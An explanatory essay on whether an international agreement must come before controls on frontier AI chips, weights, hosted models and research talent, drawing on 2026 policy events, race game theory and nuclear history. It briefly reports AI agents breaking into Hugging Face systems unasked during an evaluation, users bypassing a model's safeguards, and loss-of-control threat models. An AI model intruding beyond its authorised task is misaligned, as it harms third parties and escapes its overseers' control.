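# International agreement on frontier AI and whether it must come before control of access

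## What can be controlled and who holds it

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the strongest ones, and Chinese developers such as Moonshot AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek are some months behind. A model that finds a flaw in a hospital's software so that someone can fix it can also help a criminal break in. In 2026 the US and Chinese governments both moved to limit who may have such models.

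Access control means any limit on who may obtain AI chips or trained models, or use them. A government can impose some of these limits alone and some with allies, while others may need a rival's consent. The agreement-first claim is that all of them need it, because no restriction on access will be stable without an international agreement first. How far this claim holds depends on what a government is trying to control, because controlling a chip is very different from controlling a file, an online service or an engineer's know-how.

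### How a frontier model comes about

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model is made in stages. Developers first collect and clean huge amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they run the data through a neural network, a program made of layers of simple connected units, and adjust the strengths of the connections, called weights, whenever the network gets something wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Post-training then refines the model, for example by rewarding good answers and penalizing bad ones, and needs less computing but more labor. Finally, the developer adds a chat window, filters and web access and opens the service to users, publishes the weights, or does both. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

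Engineers use "compute" to mean both chips and the computing work that chips do. They measure the compute used to train a model in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Several laws use 10^26 FLOP as the threshold above which a model deserves special attention.

Anyone with a model's weights and enough chips can run it without the data, staff or months of training needed to produce it. The weights are very expensive to produce but cost almost nothing to copy. Some of a model's ability can also spread, more slowly, through its outputs, even if the weights never leave the company. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and the student picks up part of the teacher's ability.

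That leaves four things for a government to control: the chips, the weights, the use of hosted models (those that users reach only through the developer's servers), and the research knowledge used to build the next model.

### Chips

Chips are the easiest of the four to count. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including the chips China makes itself. Five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, though some of their data centers are outside the United States.

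The companies that train the best-known models mostly rent their compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI gets its compute chiefly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. A government that wants to control a developer's training runs can therefore act through the developer's compute providers. Most AI compute probably goes to users other than the top labs, so rules for those labs would not cover it.

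China produces little AI compute of its own. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much as Nvidia in 2026. The bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to the processor. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Smugglers make up part of the difference, and Epoch AI estimates that through 2025 they brought in computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. The range is too wide to give much more than an order of magnitude, but even the low estimate is a serious leak.

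Within its borders, a state can seize chips, refuse to license their export, or order a cloud company to stop renting them to a customer, but it cannot recover a chip that is already in a rival's data center. The computing power of newly sold chips doubles about every nine months, so a smuggled stock matters less each year unless smuggling grows at a similar pace.

### Weights

Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models to themselves. Most of the leading Chinese developers have published theirs, so anyone can download, alter and run these open-weight models on private machines. Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* notes that once a developer has released a model, neither the company nor any government can take it back. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* points out that deleting the download page has no practical effect when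 copies are already online.

Before publication a state has a good deal of power. On October 16, 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce proposed to require an export license for the weights, source code and architecture of its most advanced models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) lists three tests, any one of which would bring a model under the rule:

- training compute of at least 10^26 FLOP;
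- at least two trillion parameters (a measure of size, roughly the number of weights);
- a place in the world's top ten on some public measure, such as performance, usage or safety.

The first test would currently cover no models, since the largest Chinese training runs use about 2×10^25 FLOP. The second would cover four, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, and the third could cover almost any model, depending on whose ranking the ministry chooses. Accounts of the draft differ slightly. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) says the size and ranking tests would apply to models trained on "important data", a Chinese legal category for information that could harm national security if it leaked.

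The licensing rule is still a draft, and its comment period ended on November 15. The requirement to register such exports with the ministry took effect immediately, but which activities it covers is unsettled, according to the law firm Akin in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). Technology already in the public domain is exempt, which ChinaTalk thinks gives companies an incentive to rush to release large models before the rule becomes final.

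In a speech in July, Xi Jinping endorsed open source and also asked for "security and controllability". *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) takes this to mean that Beijing wants both and has not decided how to balance them. It is therefore too early to say that China is moving away from open-weight models.

### Hosted models

Users of a hosted model never have a copy of it, so the developer can switch it off without having to take any copies back. The developer can also watch what people do with the model and set limits on its use.

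On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. The concern was that users could bypass the safeguards on Fable 5's ability to find software flaws. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone rather than try to sort its customers by nationality. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (National Law Review, 2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The government soon lifted the controls, and access began to return on July 1, according to *Trump Administration Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic's AI Models* (Mitchell, 2026). In the meantime, *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026) reports, OpenAI's staff had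 learned that the government would approve access to their new model, GPT-5.6, "customer by customer" during a preview period.

A state can act on a hosted model within hours if the company that hosts it falls under the state's jurisdiction. This power is crude, and foreign governments have no say in its use.

By contrast, China's draft controls would restrict the export of model weights but still let foreigners use the models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026).

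### Research knowledge

The know-how for building frontier models is in unpublished code and in the heads of fairly few people. Nobody can take back what an engineer has learned, but a state can make it harder for the engineer to leave or for a foreign buyer to acquire the company.

China has restricted both AI talent and AI companies. In May 2026 The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reported that prominent researchers, founders and executives at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to travel abroad. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) reported that by September the requirement also covered the spouses and children of some of them. Beijing also forced Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a startup that had moved from China to Singapore. Both newspapers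 mention that such measures may lead ambitious engineers to go abroad early, before they become important enough to be restricted.

### Limiting access and slowing development

Public debate tends to confuse restricting who gets an existing capability with slowing the arrival of new capability, which people in the industry call pacing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for pacing in a September 2026 essay but said that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The quotation appears in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026), a write-up of an Axios report.

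The June order controlled almost nothing except access. It took Fable 5 away from customers, but apart from the trouble it caused Anthropic's foreign employees, it did not hinder work on the next model. Keeping a model in-house has the same limitation, since the lab can still use it for research while the public goes without it. A cap on training compute would delay future models but let everyone keep using today's.

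Chip controls deny compute to a rival and so slow it down, while the exporting country carries on as before. Amodei's essay calls for pacing, along with a block on chip sales to China and measures against distillation and the theft of weights. The analyst Poe Zhao, in an interview with The Indian Express, expects Beijing to weigh the competitive consequences of such a package as well as its safety benefits, which seems likely.

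A country can restrict access to what it alone holds without first reaching an international agreement. But if it slows its own development while its rivals do not, it falls behind. The initial case for an agreement is therefore much stronger for pacing development than for controlling access.

### Forms an international arrangement can take

The loosest form of agreement is a dialogue, perhaps with a channel for reporting incidents. The parties promise to talk and to warn each other, but give up nothing. The United States and China have got roughly this far. Their officials discussed an emergency mechanism for AI incidents in September, but it was not yet operational in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

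Parallel national rules go further. Each country legislates for itself, and the rules match by chance or because one government copies another. The 10^26 FLOP threshold, for example, appeared in an American executive order of 2023, then in a Californian law, and now in the Chinese draft, whose drafters say they consulted international practice. No government signed an agreement to keep the threshold, so any of them can drop it. The United States put the same threshold into an export rule in January 2025 and rescinded the rule in May.

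Members of an allied club coordinate their controls against outsiders, but they can only withhold what they have. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United Arab Emirates, signed the San Francisco Declaration, which commits them to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. China's foreign ministry objected to "closed, exclusive groupings". China has also formed a group of countries, though more for cooperation than control. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July.

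The strongest form of agreement is a binding treaty, in which states take on legal duties and accept some means of checking and enforcing them. The United States and China have nothing like this for frontier AI.

A document's title is a poor guide to where it belongs on this ladder. In 2026, President Trump and the heads of six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a domestic pact on AI safety. A former US official who used to negotiate security agreements with companies objects in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that the accord uses "should" for each company's commitments, where an enforceable agreement would use "shall". The companies are filling some of the gaps. On December 3 they agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met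 with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), but the accord gives nobody the power to make them do it.

### Why the question is urgent now

Models can now find and exploit software flaws at scale. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model had uncovered thousands of vulnerabilities, and NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026) reports that the company limited access to about 200 organizations. But criminals do not need Mythos. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that researchers at the security firm CrowdStrike found hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organizations in 14 countries. Open-weight models are also getting stronger. Kimi K3 overtook Fable 5 on a widely watched coding leaderboard within a day of its release in July, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). That was one ranking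 for one kind of programming, but no Chinese model had done it before. AI has also begun to speed up AI research, which the insiders in Freedom Bunker's account name among the fields where unreleased models have advanced sharply. If that continues, a treaty that takes two years to negotiate will apply to models far more capable than those its drafters had in mind.

### The decisions, in order

A government that has to act under these conditions faces roughly the following choices.

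1. Should it hold off on restrictions until there is an agreement, or start now?
2. Which capabilities are already out in published weights, so that the money is better spent on defense?
3. Which hosted models should it hold back, from whom, and for how long?
4. Should it restrict chips without the rival's consent, given how much smuggling to expect?
5. What does it need from the rival that it cannot get alone, and what stands in the way of a deal?
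6. If a deal is possible, what should the terms limit: training compute, particular capabilities, or release?
7. How would each side find out that the other was cheating, and would it find out in time to respond?
8. How long would the agreement last, and what should be ready for the day it fails?

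## The argument that agreement must come first

The case for waiting until there is an international agreement before restricting anything depends on an argument that people assume more often than they write out. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A state that restricts AI on its own gives ground to its rivals.
2. The rivals can supply what it withholds.
3. The state foresees this, so it relaxes the restriction or never imposes it.
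4. Therefore only a mutual commitment is stable.

The argument also assumes that each side can catch the other cheating in time. Without this, a mutual commitment is no more stable than a lone one, because a party can gain by cheating on an agreement just as a rival gains when a state imposes restrictions alone.

### Restricting access and slowing development

The argument applies poorly to chips. When Washington blocks a chip sale to China, the seller loses money, but the United States does not fall behind in AI. Chinese factories cannot make up for the blocked chips either, since Huawei's output is only a few percent of Nvidia's. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and is not a neutral witness,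 but Huawei's low output supports the claim. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, three administrations in a row have restricted these exports without an agreement with Beijing.

For hosted models, premise 2 depends on how far the alternatives lag behind. A company that loses access to Claude can switch to a Chinese model a few months behind, and for ordinary office work it may hardly notice. A criminal who wants the newest skill at finding software flaws has to wait for an open-weight model to catch up. If the restriction is meant to give hospitals and banks those months to fix their software, it can achieve that and then lapse. This benefit is missing from the agreement-first argument, in which any restriction that does not last is a failure.

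For published weights, premise 2 is true from the day of release. But a treaty would not help, because its signatories, like a single government, could not delete the copies.

When applied to slowing development, the argument no longer needs premise 2, because the rival only has to keep working and does not have to supply anyone. Premise 1 applies in full, because a country that delays its next model by six months may lose up to six months of its lead, and it falls behind if its lead was shorter than that. Premise 3 then follows fairly directly, unless the leader has time to spare or is very frightened of what it is building.

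Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that when Elon Musk endorsed slowing down in September 2026, he said research itself was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding a model would help keep it from criminals but would do nothing if a lab lost control of it on its own servers.

### The race as a game

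*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models the argument about slowing down as a game between two states trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all economically relevant work. Each state either races or pauses. Racing improves a state's chance of building superintelligence first, but a racer that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of what it built, which ruins both sides. The 15% is the researchers' own reading of expert surveys, where the median forecast for outright extinction is often around 5%.

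A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. At W = 1 the loser gets nothing. Catastrophe costs each side C, which may be greater than 1. Call s the chance that a racer's win is safe (0.85 here) and L a state's chance of losing when both sides make the same choice. A state then prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival when

C ≥ (W / (1 − s)) × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1

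and prefers to pause even against a racing rival when

C ≥ (sW / (1 − s)) × (e^B − 1) × L − 1.

B is the speed gained by racing and equals (1 − s)/σ, where σ is the uncertainty about whether the stronger side will win, or whether anyone can. Putting numbers into the two formulas gives these thresholds for C.

| Situation | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
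| Equal states, winner takes all (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal states, more uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Equal states, smaller prize (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Leader with a 90% chance of winning (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | always | 1.0 |
| The state behind that leader | 3.7 | 16.8 |

Suppose two equal states both think a catastrophe would be five times as bad as winning would be good. In the winner-takes-all case, each will pause if it is sure the other will too, and race if it is not. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Trust. The agreement-first claim is right here, because a treaty that both sides could check would change what they do. If the ratio is below 1.6, each state would rather race even against a rival that kept its word, so a treaty would also have to punish cheating. If it is above 8.9, neither state needs a treaty to pause.

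A clear lead changes the result. With C still at 5, a leader with a 90% chance of winning pauses whatever the other side does, and the state behind then prefers to pause too, so no agreement is necessary. But if both put C at 2, the leader pauses and the state behind races to overtake it, a case the researchers call Subversion.

The model is crude. Its two players each move once and agree on how bad a catastrophe would be. Its definition of a pause is also odd, because when both states pause, one of them still ends up with safe superintelligence. That is closer to both sides proceeding with great care than to both stopping, and it makes pausing look better than it would be.

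There is a little experimental evidence on how players behave when they are losing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players chose in each round between safe development, which moved a player one step, and unsafe development, which moved a player one and a half. After five rounds the race could end at any time, and whoever was ahead won 100 units. Falling behind pushed players toward unsafe development. But unsafe development also earned more in every round, and only players who won or tied risked a setback. The game therefore models the fear of losing but not the shared disaster that is supposed to make states hesitate.

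### If superintelligence endangers everyone

Advocates of a treaty have a shorter argument that agreement must come first. If superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, a state that pauses alone does not protect its own people, however long it sustains the pause.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains the full text of a proposed treaty and acknowledges its drawbacks. The treaty would give up the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and cost industry and financial markets money. Its drafters accept these drawbacks because they think racing is worse. In one scenario in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), countries first build the means to monitor and restrict dangerous AI work. They may later halt frontier development worldwide until researchers have good reason to think it can safely resume.

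But the treaty depends on governments sharing the belief behind it. In the game above, a state that fears catastrophe enough stops without a treaty, and a state that hardly fears it has a strong incentive to cheat. A treaty matters most to governments between those extremes. Roussel and colleagues think governments are moving into this middle range. They cite the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. American polls are weak evidence of what Xi Jinping believes, and they don't settle what the US president believes. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump responded to calls for a slowdown by saying "whoever wins AI wins". The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* notes that this amounts to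 setting the winner's advantage at its maximum, which leaves the least room for agreement.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their employers may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then outrun anyone's ability to control them, and that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The last claim is premise 1 applied to development, but the letter does not discuss restricting access.

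The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* points out that this let people who disagree about whether it is time to slow down sign the same letter. Danny Sawyer of Google signed although he thinks deliberate pacing is extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. He would still rather have a plan than react in a panic. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, was firmer about the need for international action, writing "This works only if it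 is done internationally" in a comment quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal 'real AI risk'*.

So the letter supports a modest version of the agreement-first claim, in which the tools come first, then the agreement, then any large slowdown. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that assessed the letter, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to start preparing verification measures. That work can begin without either government promising to slow down.

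### Amodei's three steps

Dario Amodei signed the letter and then published his own plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that since about the summer, AI has been speeding up the development of the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to attack those systems. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk, provided researchers use the time well.

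The plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its training and safety practices. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They need government help, since some kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.
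3. **Global coordination.** Democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China. Amodei would begin with a ban on AI help for biological weapons, then seek testing before release, and then a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He thinks a full pause is unlikely.

He says the steps need not come strictly in order. A company can take the first step tomorrow, and talks with China can start before the second is complete.

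Amodei accepts premise 1 for development. He thinks democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over Chinese projects, so he wants to lengthen that lead with tighter chip controls and measures against distillation. This would give American companies more time to spend on safety. Anthropic argues similarly in its May paper that talks with China go best when the United States is well ahead, and that closing the loopholes might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. This reverses the agreement-first claim, because restrictions on access come first and are meant to make an agreement possible.

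In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks what the United States is supposed to lead in. A country can be ahead on model benchmarks and behind in factories, energy or robots. He also warns that a very large American lead might convince Beijing that its time to act was running out, and so provoke the conflict the lead was meant to prevent.

The New Indian Express objects that the plan asks the United States to slow down and pull ahead at the same time, and that a laggard stops racing when it fears catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. The formulas support the second point. In the winner-takes-all case, the threshold at which the laggard will pause rises from 1.6 at parity to 3.7 when the leader has a 90% chance of winning, so a larger gap makes the laggard less willing to stop. But a larger gap also makes the laggard's choice matter less. If the leader pauses and the laggard races,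 the laggard wins about a third of the time when the leader would otherwise have a 90% chance of winning, and about 4% of the time when that chance would be 99%. Chip controls can therefore limit the consequences if China races, even if they don't persuade it to pause.

The evaluators have critics too. Amodei models them on bank examiners, but bank examiners work for the banking supervisor, whereas the AI companies invite and contract these evaluators themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* adds that the labs have given evaluators some access, but not full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

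By the end of November Anthropic had slowed down a little without a treaty or a law. It put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and barred new frontier models from helping to build their successors for the first 14 days. Amodei wants Congress to make that 60 to 90 days for everyone. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he also thinks American labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is roughly an eighth to a quarter of that lead. Meanwhile, Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. Premise 3 therefore does not always hold, since one company did slow down alone, but the slowdown was about as small as premise 1 implies.

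### Slowing down alone from in front

Some people think the United States could go much further by itself. Officials and executives often say that Chinese labs keep up by distilling American models, and also that China will overtake America if it slows. *America First*, an essay prompted by the July letter, points out that these two claims are in tension. If Chinese progress follows American progress, slowing the American models that the public can use might slow everyone without a treaty. A follower can catch up with a stopped leader by copying, but it needs its own research and chips to get ahead. Anthropic cites an estimate that stronger controls would leave the United States with roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

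*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* also estimates a larger American lead than Amodei does, especially if the test is whether China would go on to push the frontier much further. The essay challenges him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. His answer would help show how much of his opposition to a pause depends on China, because he also gives other reasons. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of AI's benefits and partly because he believes careful developers can build it safely.

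*America First* admits that its argument is speculation. Nobody has measured how much of a Chinese model's ability comes from American outputs. Chinese labs have also invented techniques that American labs now use, and they stay within months of the frontier with far less compute.

A second problem would remain even with better measurement. The essay imagines companies slowing their releases while internal work continues at nearly full speed. That would protect the American lead and deny Chinese labs models to learn from, but it would restrict access while barely slowing development. The Hugging Face breach happened during an internal evaluation, and one of the models involved was unreleased, so holding back the product would not have prevented it. To reduce that kind of danger, a country has to slow internal work too, which starts to use up its lead. How long the lead would last depends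 heavily on how fast a rival can advance without a leader to copy.

### A coalition of democracies

A club of democracies is a middle option between acting alone and a deal with China. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei proposed that democracies share chips and chipmaking equipment among themselves and deny them to adversaries. Members would also coordinate their safety rules and defend each other. Other countries could join as they met the standards, and the advantages of membership would encourage them to do so.

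Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, replies that the dangers Amodei describes would cross the coalition's borders. A biological weapon designed with AI would threaten both members and outsiders. Inspectors would have to monitor countries outside the coalition, which are unlikely to obey rules they had no part in writing. Ryan wants the United Nations General Assembly to start a process on verification now, with the most exposed countries helping to set the standards. The New Indian Express makes a similar complaint from India's position, arguing that every measure for slowing China also slows whichever country is in third place.

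This objection is much stronger against using the coalition to slow AI worldwide than against using it to withhold chips. Such a coalition could plausibly include the countries that make the critical chips and equipment, among them Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. These countries can refuse to sell without persuading anyone else that the refusal is legitimate, but they cannot make China stop a training run on chips it already has.

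Ryan concedes that verification is hard. In 2001 the United States rejected an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention after a decade of work. He takes the difficulty as a reason to begin early, which seems right, but it is also a reason not to delay everything else until there is an agreement. Amodei expects AI comparable to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" within a year or two if current trends continue. Ryan himself calls coordination among democracies a beginning.

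### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a way to restrain a rival that requires no promise from it. The paper argues that if one country seems close to an AI that would let it dominate the others, the others will sabotage the project. They might begin with covert cyberattacks on the training run and, if those failed, attack the data centers. Since every country can foresee this, none should try to gain such dominance. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

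If this works, the conclusion that only a mutual commitment is stable is false even for development, because fear of attack would also create stability. Such threats would not deter terrorists, so the strategy relies on ordinary access control against them. Governments would track high-end chips, stop smuggling and perhaps build location checks into the hardware.

But deterrence needs more cooperation than it first appears to. The proposal calls for countries to tell each other how they would respond to particular actions, to build data centers far from cities, and to let rivals see some of what happens inside them. Governments could do some of this without signing anything, but it would be strange for them to open their data centers to a rival without even an informal agreement on what the rival may do with the information.

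The threat also works only if the country making it can identify what to attack. According to The New Indian Express, a data center where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering questions about recipes. A country that cannot tell the difference may strike too late or hit a harmless building. The threat can also start a war instead of preventing one. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were nearing human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Such action would be MAIM with the United States as the target, and whether it counted as stabilizing would depend on whether the United States backed down.

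### Questions that evidence could answer

Much of the disagreement comes down to facts that governments and companies could establish, or at least estimate better than they do now.

1. **How much of a new Chinese model's ability comes from American models?** *America First* proposes this as a standard measurement. Developers could compare how quickly Chinese models improve at skills that American companies sell to everyone and at skills they have withheld. A large difference would strengthen the case for slowing public releases alone.
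2. **How long is the lead in the capabilities that matter?** For each dangerous skill, evaluators can count the months between the first American model to pass a test and the first Chinese one. A single figure for "AI" hides too much.
3. **Does the lead shrink when the leader waits?** Anthropic's delay until January is a small trial. It will probably reveal more about Google and OpenAI than about China, since they have not stopped.
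4. **How soon do users replace a hosted model that a government has taken away?** Fable 5 was unavailable for nearly three weeks in June. Usage figures from other providers would show where its customers went and what they could no longer do.
5. **What will each government give up to avoid losing control of AI?** Speeches are poor evidence. A government that delayed a valuable project of its own for safety reasons, with no rival doing the same, would have shown that it puts a high cost on catastrophe.
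6. **Can an outsider tell what a data center is doing?** A company could run training on some days and ordinary customer work on others, and have inspectors guess which was which. If they guessed badly, that would count against a speed limit on self-improvement and against deterrence by sabotage, though hardly at all against controls on who may buy a chip.

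## Nuclear technology and encryption as tests of the argument

The United States has twice tried to keep a powerful technology from other countries before they had agreed to any limits. After 1945 it guarded the atomic bomb, and in the 1990s it restricted exports of strong encryption software, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. Many of the nuclear controls lasted, but most of the encryption controls collapsed. The lack of an agreement does not explain the difference, because an international arrangement supported the encryption controls from 1996, while no treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons existed until 1968.

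### Two American plans for the bomb

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, both of which are made from uranium ore. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, advised that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they thought only international agreements could provide security after that.

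Early in 1946 the State Department asked five consultants for a plan to control atomic energy internationally. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) concluded unanimously that the obvious treaty, in which countries promise not to build bombs and inspectors check, would not work. Peaceful atomic energy and bombs need much the same materials and plants until a late stage, so inspectors would have to judge a country's intentions. A single enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, who would have to check staff as well as instruments.

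Their alternative, set out in the Acheson-Lilienthal report, was an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium and run every mine, enrichment plant and plutonium reactor. Countries could still do research and run safer reactors under license. This would make inspection much simpler, because any mine or enrichment plant outside the Authority would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The Authority would also spread its plants around the world, so that if one country seized those on its soil, the others would have some too.

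Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's negotiator at the United Nations, presented a revised version on June 14, 1946 (speech text in Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). He kept the Authority but added "condign punishments" for violators, which no great power could escape by using its Security Council veto. Andrei Gromyko made a Soviet counterproposal five days later. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) compares the three plans, which differ most on sanctions and the order of steps.

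| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous plants | The Authority | The Authority, with more room for private mining companies | National governments |
| What happens to a violator | Other countries get early warning and respond as they choose | Swift punishment, with no veto | Punishment under each country's own laws, with the veto intact |
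| When the United States gives up its bombs | At a stage left to negotiation | After the controls and punishments are working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |

Both American plans began with raw materials and dealt with the American bombs late. Barnard and colleagues did not require the United States to stop making bombs when the Authority opened. But they accepted that the United States would have to share some secrets early, and Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save a capable rival up to a year.

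### Why the Soviet Union refused

The commission approved the plan on December 30, with ten countries in favor and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported that Gromyko again objected to losing the veto. Since the Soviet Union could still use its veto in the Security Council, its objection ended the plan in practice.

The veto got more attention than it deserved. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could do whatever they thought necessary, including go to war, with or without a vote. He thought the real problem was the order of the steps. The Soviet Union had two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and under the plan it would have to give up both first. The United States could then learn what it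 had and still abandon the agreement and keep its bombs.

A fairer sequence might not have helped either. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* notes that Stalin had ordered a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, after one of his scientific advisers complained that Moscow seemed to oppose any inspection. But Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. OSTI, the US energy department's technical information office, says that Washington, which was demobilizing its army while Soviet troops remained in Europe, also would not surrender its bomb without adequate controls.

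Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks would have failed for any of several reasons. One is that, even under different leaders, inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have revealed far more about the Soviet Union than its government thought safe.

This part of the history fits the agreement-first argument for slowing development, since neither side would stop while the other might continue. But a government that insisted on a treaty before imposing any controls would have waited 22 years.

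### What secrecy and uranium purchases achieved

Restricted Data (2013), a blog on the history of nuclear secrecy, dates the harshest secrecy clause in the atomic energy bill to April 1946, a month after Barnard and colleagues finished their report. American politicians were thus working on secrecy and international control at the same time, without waiting for an international agreement.

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made the U.S. government the owner of all bomb material in the country and banned its export. Passing secret atomic data to another country could carry the death penalty. The law barred even exchanges about industrial uses until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Congress thus put control before international agreement, but it provided that any later treaty would override conflicting parts of the law.

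The first country hurt by the new law was Britain, an ally. British scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb program, and Britain expected to go on sharing its results. Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* describes how the British government, once cut off, secretly began its own weapons program in January 1947. It tested a bomb in October 1952. American secrecy probably delayed the British bomb somewhat, but so did Britain's ruined economy, and nobody can separate the two effects. Full cooperation resumed in 1958, when Britain already had its own bombs.

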